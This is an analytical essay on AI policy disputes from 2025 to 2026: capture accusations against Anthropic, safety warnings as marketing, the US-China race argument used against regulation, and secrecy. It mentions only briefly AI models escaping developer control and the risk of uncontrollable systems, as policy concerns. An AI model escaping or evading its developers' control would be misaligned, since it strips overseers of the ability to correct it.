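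In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks criticizes the lower computing threshold, pointing out that it is about 100 times below the computing behind the leading models and could cover developers of much weaker ones. But the June framework also has a financial threshold, so a firm with $40 million in revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt however much computing it used. His objection would be serious if Congress kept the computing threshold and dropped the financial one.

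Amodei made a broader version of this reply in August, after Sacks had accused him of capture on a podcast. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences and is known for long queues. Kahn adds that regulation has not stopped San Francisco from having more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. But the expense of training also makes compliance costs look less important, since anyone trying to compete at the frontier already has to raise billions of dollars for computing, and another $20 million would not determine whether they could compete.

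Even with the thresholds, a firm with $600 million in revenue would pay the full amount, so medium-sized competitors would be worst off. A well-funded newcomer could also cross Anthropic's research-spending threshold before it had sold much.

Rules could also hurt small companies that they don't cover. Many custom models start as open-weight models, which a larger developer trains and then lets anyone download and modify. If a rule made that developer afraid to publish its models, small companies would lose the models they build on. I think this is a better argument than the one about audit fees. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks, but nobody can judge whether a rule does both until it is written.

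Exempting small firms is also hard to reconcile with the danger that Amodei describes. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its maker has few customers, and safety advocates have long worried about small models whose safeguards users can remove. In its June framework, Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Such a threshold could cover small firms that are now exempt, and a stronger case that small developers are dangerous would make it harder to promise them an exemption.

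Anthropic could still gain an advantage over companies of its own size. It has already invited outside evaluators in and has asked governments to require other frontier developers to do the same. A law requiring what Anthropic already does would cost its rivals more than it cost Anthropic, as in Salop and Scheffman's theory. The proposed waiting period is evidence against this reading, because it would slow Anthropic too. According to Parekh, Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait but wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days.

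A shared limit on the pace of AI development has a different commercial attraction. Companies spend heavily to keep up with one another, and all of them might save money if they agreed to slow down. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He admitted that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Agreements between rivals to restrain themselves can draw scrutiny under American competition law because they may harm customers. But a limit on the most capable models is a strange way to protect a leader from smaller firms, since it gives those firms time to catch up.

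### A weak law as the prize

So far the bootlegger has wanted strict rules. But an industry that expects to be regulated anyway may gain more from a law that looks strict and does little, especially if that law prevents a better one.

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) about what regulatory capture might look like in the United States. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the interviews they named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems get attention, as a way for companies to get what they want, and in 13 they named direct advocacy. The interviews show what experts expect to go wrong, but can't establish how often it does.

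Thomas Metcalf worries more about the safety rules themselves. In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), he argues that public support for regulating AI does not protect the regulation from capture, and that researchers on AI safety and ethics have given the problem too little attention. He reasons from incentives and does not measure capture in any AI law. His argument is a good reason to read a bill's details before supporting it, whoever drafted it.

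In October 2026 Politico published one such bill, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Many of its angriest critics were advocates of AI safety. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

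Even then, the Commerce Department would have needed a blocking order from a federal court, which would have owed no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft told judges to consider the harm such an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it did not tell them to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

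Under the draft, evaluators would have certified themselves and could have taken payment from the companies they examined. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft also did not authorise the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

The preemption clause is the most awkward part for Anthropic. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei had written in June that Anthropic helped pass all three. The draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would override the three state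 laws too, but it would license evaluators and make blocking a model easier.

These details depart from the bill's stated purpose, as the sulphur rule did. Nearly all of them favour the companies that the bill would regulate, but they do little to keep out start-ups. The draft is therefore evidence of the kind of capture that Wei's experts feared, but it hardly supports Sacks's version.

It doesn't show that Anthropic's warnings are insincere. Hashim himself thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research. He attributes its weaknesses to Anthropic wanting protection from officials after an unpredictable administration had targeted it. A company can sincerely fear both AI and the government that would regulate it. Amodei's June essay had already asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

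Anthropic soon promised changes. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough". Six weeks later Amodei published his November outline, which would leave states mostly free to pass stricter laws and give the government power to stop training. The outline is much stricter than the leaked draft bill, but it is only an essay, so the fair test will be the text that Anthropic's lobbyists next take to Congress. The draft changed because a leak exposed it to criticism, which is a good reason to publish such proposals from the start.

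### Danger as advertising

A warning can sell a product by implying that the product is powerful. People have accused AI companies of this since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued a piece of text in a fairly convincing style. OpenAI withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full version in November.

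By November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two young researchers had already published their own copy of the full model in August, so the restriction no longer offered much protection. Many people remember GPT-2 as the model supposedly too dangerous to release, and it was weak by later standards. But OpenAI had been less dramatic than the headlines. It called the staged release an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

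The publicity from OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 may have helped it raise money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019, five months after the announcement, but nobody has shown that the warning contributed to the investment, and investors had other reasons to be impressed. The warning could not have brought in customers for a commercial language model, because OpenAI had none to sell until 2020.

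Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, but with much better evidence. It said the model was exceptionally good at hacking and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

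Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, putting it about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The practical improvement in finding flaws was unclear. An attacker must both find and exploit a flaw, but many publicly known flaws remain unrepaired, so better exploitation is dangerous by itself.

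Epoch's findings support Anthropic's main reason for caution, but they are more modest than Amodei's later claim, in June, that Mythos proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become tools of national strategic consequence. A seven-month lead also suggests that other developers would have reached the same level by about November, so the restriction could give defenders only months to prepare.

GPT-2 and Mythos Preview were both good publicity, and each company decided who got access. The misuse feared from GPT-2 was mostly a forecast, but outsiders could check much of what Anthropic said about Mythos. Anthropic's warning was mostly true, even though it also served as advertising. The attack on Hugging Face in July also made the danger of AI hacking hard to dismiss as salesmanship.

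In September, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, the Associated Press asked what technology leaders had to gain from saying that their own products could endanger humanity. Its report, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), suggests that the answer may lie in the coming midterm elections and in the money that the companies and their investors stood to make from the listings. Experts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

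Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. This is good evidence that it didn't invent the warnings for the listing, but a company can still choose a profitable moment to repeat them more forcefully. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which is a stronger answer in principle because a pause can cost money.

A lot of money was at stake. Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling potential investors about a market worth $30 trillion a year, and that it was ahead of OpenAI at the time. Companies that sell shares must disclose serious risks to investors, so some gloomy language before a listing is ordinary legal caution. But that requirement doesn't explain essays calling for the whole industry to slow down.

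Anthropic's shares, by then publicly listed, rose about 8 per cent in early trading on 30 November, when Amodei published his plan and announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model. Investors may have liked the prospect of regulation, or of lower spending, or something unrelated. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that a call for slower AI must frighten shareholders.

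Warnings also have commercial costs. Gavin Baker, an investor, complained in August that Amodei's gloom was turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres, which AI companies need to grow. Baker's complaint and Sacks's charge of capture can both be true if warnings help Anthropic but hurt the industry as a whole. But if warning of danger were such an effective way to sell products, more companies would probably do it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, observes that the nuclear power industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe, and considers the AI companies' behaviour a cunning innovation. The contrast could also mean that most businesses have good reason to think frightening the public hurts sales.

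### Diversion from present harms

Kayser-Bril, who writes for the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes the best-known argument that catastrophe claims are a distraction. Tobacco companies used to answer evidence against cigarettes by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies have found a more effective tactic, talking about speculative future dangers instead of documented present ones. In early 2023 European politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the AI Act they were negotiating threatened the industry's profits. Warnings about the end of civilisation, he argues, made those problems look small and made the companies look like the only people able to control their creations.

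The argument doesn't require executives to have planned the story in secret; Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that they noticed how well it worked. Nor does it require anyone to stop caring about present harms. Legislators have limited time, so discussing runaway superintelligence leaves them less of it to question companies about problems such as biased hiring tools. A company can also discuss a future catastrophe at length without admitting liability because, unlike present harms, it doesn't yet have victims who can sue.

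Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar point to the Associated Press in September 2026. She said Silicon Valley is more comfortable talking about unproven threats than about surveillance, environmental damage or AI in war. She pointed out that military AI systems "are already used to kill people".

The agency also lists the hacking incidents among the neglected subjects, but they fit the argument less well. Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, and urged every frontier company to act as if it had been the one involved. That drew attention to the attack, even if he used it to argue for the wrong remedy.

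Some of Kayser-Bril's history is also wrong or too simple. He writes that American government documents "e.g. from 2016" never list societal collapse among the risks of AI. The White House's main report on AI that year, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, did mention something at least as bad. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the passage, which describes a scenario in which people end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that has long warned of this danger.)

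But the same report supports his broader point. In it, a government committee concluded that worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", a line Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) also highlighted. The committee recommended working on existing security, privacy and safety problems, partly because this would also be the best preparation for anything worse. Officials in 2016 knew about the catastrophe claim and decided not to base policy on it. Kayser-Bril is right that their priorities later changed, but AI companies did not introduce them to the claim.

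Part of the business world was trying to calm people down at the time. MIRI's post includes a submission in which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, dismissed "hypothetical fears of rogue AI" as a misunderstanding of the technology. If industry later used the fear of extinction, others had already been promoting that fear for years, some of them against industry's wishes.

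His account of 2023 mixes up different companies. Elon Musk did sign a public letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he started his own AI company the same year, so it is reasonable to doubt his motives. Altman and Amodei did not sign that letter, but in May they signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which did not call for a pause.

European legislators also kept the AI Act's bans and its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, when they adopted it in 2024. They added duties for developers of general-purpose models that the Commission's 2021 proposal had lacked. The Commission did try to delay important parts of the Act in November 2025, more than two years after its president had quoted the extinction statement. To justify the delay, it cited the need for simpler rules and a more competitive Europe, not fear of superintelligence.

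Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the distraction argument on the public. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025) reports their three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out interesting-looking results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

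People worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This suggests that the public doesn't have a fixed amount of concern, with more fear of one thing leaving less for another.

This is strong evidence against a simple version of the argument, that a frightening story makes ordinary people forget about bias or false information. It is much weaker evidence about legislators. Survey participants can be very worried about ten things at once, but a committee can hold only so many hearings and a legislature can pass only so many bills, and no one in the experiments had to choose between a law on biological weapons and a law on hiring software. The experiments also measured the effect of only a few headlines, while companies can spend years talking to the same officials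 and offering them experts.

Wei's interviewees often named agenda-setting, and this is the sort of influence that worried them. A proper test would compare what legislators did before and after the warnings of 2023: how many hearings they held on each subject, whom they invited to testify, and which bills they let lapse. Surveys of the public, however large, cannot measure these things.

The laws that passed are only a rough guide, since we can't know what legislators would have done without the warnings. Colorado adopted a law against AI discrimination in May 2024, a year after the extinction statement, and later postponed it. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 and a companion chatbot safety law two weeks later. Even Anthropic's leaked bill, which would have removed state rules on catastrophic risk, would have left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

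## How is the race with China used against regulation?

Developers who warn of catastrophe usually ask for rules, while people who invoke the race with China more often ask the government to drop rules, delay them or stop others from making them. In 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said America should out-innovate China and not burden its developers with "European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says its supporters believe an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring.

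The argument has four premises:

1. China is racing toward the same goal as the United States.
2. Coming second would be a disaster.
3. Regulation would slow American developers enough to matter.
4. China will not restrain its own developers.

The argument fails if any of these is false, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Is China racing for the same thing?

China wants to lead in AI. A 2017 government plan set the goal of becoming a world leader by 2030. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master advanced chips. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, concludes that party leaders see AI as a contest for national survival.

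American politicians often have in mind a more specific race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, or to the superintelligence that might follow. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds little sign of that goal in Chinese policy. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which the article describes as necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI.

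The article draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim of how technology companies have used the race with China. One of the four wrote the article, and Hashim edits Transformer. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risk that also funds the centre where the writer is a resident journalist. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded two research institutes that helped shape the Biden administration's China policy. The article criticises that policy, so its funding is not a simple explanation for its conclusions.

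Published plans are also limited evidence because, as Abiri points out, Beijing makes policy in private, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from speeches and rules. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money for it than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

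Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. But a laboratory that stays out of a race because it lacks chips may join when it gets them. Rendall and colleagues conclude only that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The United States and China clearly compete over AI, but there is little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence.

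### Would second place be a disaster?

If the United States fell behind in AI, it would lose money, influence and some military advantage. This would be a disaster only if the winner could keep its lead, and Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear quickly. He cites figures from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Abiri says the lead shrank because computing became more efficient, developers published their models, and researchers took their knowledge with them when they changed jobs.

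These numbers probably exaggerate how far China had caught up, because two models that both score near the maximum on an old test look alike even if one is much better at harder work. Still, in late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only some months behind the American frontier. Supporters of the race argument can fairly say that China is a capable competitor and that a long American pause could give away the lead. The same gap supports Abiri's argument, because it suggests that America cannot expect to keep any advantage for long.

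A few months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself, because the first country to automate AI research might pull away from everyone else. Abiri's figures end in early 2025 and cannot rule this out. Rendall and colleagues report that some experts fear superintelligence could find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence, while others think countermeasures or espionage would cancel the advantage.

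But an AI system powerful enough to give one country lasting dominance would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. The case for testing such a system before anyone relies on it therefore grows with the danger of coming second.

### How much would rules slow each side?

Abiri argues that well-designed regulation can even speed up innovation, but his evidence comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms try out new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the time to authorisation by 40 per cent, and firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Those firms may have been better to begin with, and the time saving is relative to ordinary regulation, not to no regulation. Abiri also concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks'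 costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

How much a rule delays American developers depends on what it requires. Suppose they are six months ahead and the government takes 30 days to examine each finished model before release. The public gets every model a month late, but the developers can work on the next one in the meantime, so their lead in the laboratory is still six months.

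Amodei's proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor could shorten the lead by much more. If a new generation arrived every six months and each lost two months to the wait, three generations would use up the whole lead. This is a worst case, because developers could keep working with their older models. The race argument is therefore a serious objection to a waiting period that binds only American developers, but a weak objection to publishing a safety plan. It is no objection to a rule that makes developers protect their models from theft, because that would help preserve the lead.

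China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, so the claim that it will not regulate is wrong as usually stated. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a generative AI service to the public, and Baidu waited about six months for permission to release its chatbot, Ernie Bot. Yet when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks wrote that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." DeepSeek's success also was not evidence that Biden's order had slowed anyone down.

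A better version of the claim is that China will not slow its most advanced research. Its rules cover public services more than laboratory work, and they require "core socialist values" as well as security. Regulators also dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the 2023 draft. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, thinks this lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

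### The same race, for and against chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Supporters of these export controls have a serious security case. The most capable models need huge numbers of chips, which also have military uses, and America and its allies control much of the supply. Ng's remark about the shortage in China suggests the controls have had some effect. The controls are also a way for America to stay ahead without giving up safety rules at home. Amodei has long argued for tighter controls, warning that China could overtake America "economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first.

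Nvidia, which sells the chips, has used the race to argue against the controls, calling them "misguided" and saying that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks likewise thinks it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" on its cover and decided to let Nvidia sell certain chips to China again. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the decision angered national security experts in Washington.

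The two sides mean different things by winning. Amodei wants democracies to build the most powerful AI first, while Sacks wants the world to run on "the American technology stack". Both could be sincere, but Amodei's position also suits Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, and Sacks's suits Nvidia, which earns money from exports.

The disagreement also matters for domestic regulation. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". Someone who agrees with him has less reason to fear a catastrophe, but also less reason to fear losing the race to China. A race for market share is ordinary trade competition, and governments do not normally suspend safety rules to win it.

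### How companies have used the argument

Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete with it, according to *New Yorker* reporting cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one person's judgement of Altman's motives, but no evidence of such a project has become public.

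Mark Zuckerberg used the race with China to argue against regulation when he testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. He said that if America restricted technologies such as facial recognition, it would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Abiri reports that his notes also included a reply to any senator who wanted to break up Facebook, saying that this would strengthen Chinese companies. Two years earlier, he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. The scandal had nothing to do with China, so the race claim mainly changed the subject. Rendall and colleagues quote him still making the claim in August 2026, when he recommended "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

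In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety testing, warned that it would let China take the lead. The next spring the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, invoked it in every proposal. OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and let developers train on copyrighted work. It also cited that competition in arguing for a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead of state laws, which it said could undermine national security.

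Some of these connections are reasonable, since a country that cannot power its data centres will fall behind. The copyright argument is weaker. A Chinese developer that ignores copyright does get more training data, but the same reasoning would excuse American companies from any law that a Chinese competitor ignores.

Google and Anthropic made requests similar to OpenAI's. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Anthropic supported American dominance and wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, though it also wanted officials to be able to test powerful models.

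### Preemption in 2025 and 2026

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters of the moratorium said America would lose the AI race to China without it. Despite this argument, the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump tried again in December with an executive order that also appealed to a race for supremacy. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) describes the order as "banning state-level AI regulations". That is too strong, because a president cannot repeal state laws, and California's SB 53 took effect a few weeks later.

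Companies can fairly complain about following fifty different sets of rules, but that complaint does not depend on competition with China. But the moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a national rule. It also covered software for decisions such as hiring, which has little to do with who builds the most powerful model. The main proposals of 2026, including the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft, would still override state laws on catastrophic risk, but they would at least replace them with federal ones.

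### The order Trump postponed in May 2026

The race claim had more success against a much milder measure, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that the White House prepared in May 2026. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework under which companies would share new models with the government before release. Officials were worried about what systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could do to computer security. The government would have tested models to find and fix weaknesses in public networks and important infrastructure. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026), the draft did not require federal approval.

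Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) quotes his explanation: "We’re leading China, we’re leading everybody". He said he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead.

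Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Sacks had told the president he feared voluntary vetting would work like a licence and slow down new releases, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. The fear of slower releases is a race argument. The worry about a later administration has more to do with control, specifically what a future government might do with the system. In his public explanation, Trump mentioned only the lead over China.

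Trump issued an order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancellation. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) noted that it was not immediately clear how much the text had changed. America's position relative to China can hardly have changed in twelve days, so either the new text was much better or the danger to America's lead had never been great.

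The argument returned in September, when Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the president sees AI leadership as central to the contest with China and prefers minimal regulation. The objection was stronger this time, because a slowdown could shrink the US lead far more than a 30-day review could.

### How common is the argument?

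Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of regulatory capture in 100 news articles. They first listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, private meetings and officials taking jobs in industry. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had put together on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

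They found 249 instances of the mechanisms. They also recorded the arguments people used to justify them, which appeared in 49 of the articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. "National interest", which includes the AI race and fears of falling behind, came third. Competitiveness was fourth with 12, so the count for national interest lies between 12 and 15.

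These numbers are uncertain, and another team might well count differently. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion and left out anything they could not agree on. The study also does not try to measure how much capture occurs. Its results suggest that the race claim is a regular part of the case against regulation but not the main part, at least before the fight over the moratorium.

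*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Witnesses and senators kept returning to three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building technology that serves the nation's values and interests. Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism". William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, asked senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, warned them not to copy China's state-driven regulation. The race argument makes strict rules sound slow, and Gupta's warning also makes them sound foreign.

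Leach believes that senators picked up this way of talking from industry, but the examples do not establish that. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, spoke about Chinese AI reinforcing Communist Party values at the first hearing, and Dally and Gupta testified at later ones. Politicians may have come to worry about China on their own, in which case the companies were speaking to people who already agreed with them.

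### Deregulation on both sides

Abiri's title plays on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself. In his version, each government cuts safety rules because it fears the other. New capabilities spread within months, so neither keeps its lead, but the added risk lasts because both face the same dangerous technology with fewer protections. He expects the harm to begin with cyberattacks and disinformation, continue with help for people making biological weapons, and end with systems that nobody can control.

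American rules cannot stop a terrorist from downloading a Chinese model, but some of the safeguards that Abiri wants would help even then. Requiring companies that make DNA to order to check what their customers are buying would make an attack harder whichever model the attacker used. Rules that bind only American developers protect less, because they do not cover foreign models. Abiri therefore has a strong case against general deregulation, but he does not show that America could safely ignore what China does.

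Claiming that there is a race can also help create one. The Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one anecdote, but those people would hear the same reply as American reformers, that the rival will not wait.

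Chip controls carry a similar risk. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" of escalating American controls and Chinese responses, and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also argues that the American approach could lead to conflict and wreck progress toward a global safety framework. These risks count against Amodei's version of the race as well as Trump's, although supporters of the controls can answer that China would have wanted its own chip industry anyway.

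Governments could negotiate with China to test the belief that it will not restrain itself. Earlier in 2026 the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge. By early October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), Trump had turned down calls to co-operate on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi. An agreement might have failed anyway, since each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. But a government that declines to ask its rival for restraint has weak grounds for using the rival's behaviour to justify avoiding rules at home.

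## When does danger justify secrecy?

Claims about an AI race and claims about catastrophe can both be used to justify secrecy. A company or government may want to keep a useful technique from a rival, or a dangerous one from an attacker. Secrecy is sometimes right, because publishing the facts would cause the harm that the warning is about. But whoever asks for secrecy usually holds the only evidence that it is needed, and secrecy can also hide mistakes.

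### Facts that are dangerous to publish

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, discusses the risks of spreading true information. For example, publishing a flaw in widely used software before its maker has fixed it shows attackers a way in. Security researchers therefore usually tell the maker first and publish later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it restricted Mythos Preview.

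Secrecy may also have slowed the German bomb programme. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in New York found that very pure graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and Szilard pressed them not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe got a discouraging result from less pure graphite, and Germany came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, since German officials also thought pure graphite too expensive. But secrecy is easiest to defend in a case like this, where the Americans withheld a specific measurement that a rival lacked and could have used at once.

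Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything about the company's safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing. Withholding commercially sensitive information can also serve safety, because a training method that speeds up Anthropic would speed up its competitors too, and Amodei wants the whole field to go slower. But even a company that thought AI was harmless would want to protect its trade secrets, so withholding a training method reveals little about the motive.

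The argument for secrecy is much weaker for a company's errors or its reasons for releasing a model, because that information could help a regulator but could seldom help an attacker.

### Two secrets that came out

In October 1948 an American B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying disclosure would harm national security. The trial judge offered to read the report privately and decide for himself whether it would. When the government refused that too, he ruled for the widows.

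In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court voted six to three to reverse the decision. It held that the government may withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. Judges must decide whether the claim is justified, but they should not demand to see the document if the circumstances already make the danger plausible. None of the judges had read the report. The widows later settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

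The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and Judith Loether, a daughter of one of the engineers, found it online in 2000. It contained no details of the secret equipment, but it described an engine fire, missing heat shields that the Air Force had ordered to reduce the risk of fires, and civilians who had not been properly briefed on how to escape. The families accused the government of deceiving the Supreme Court. A federal appeals court rejected this claim in 2005 because it thought the Air Force might have been trying to protect information in the report about how the B-29 worked. The officials may have been honest, but the secrecy still kept evidence of negligence from the people suing over it.

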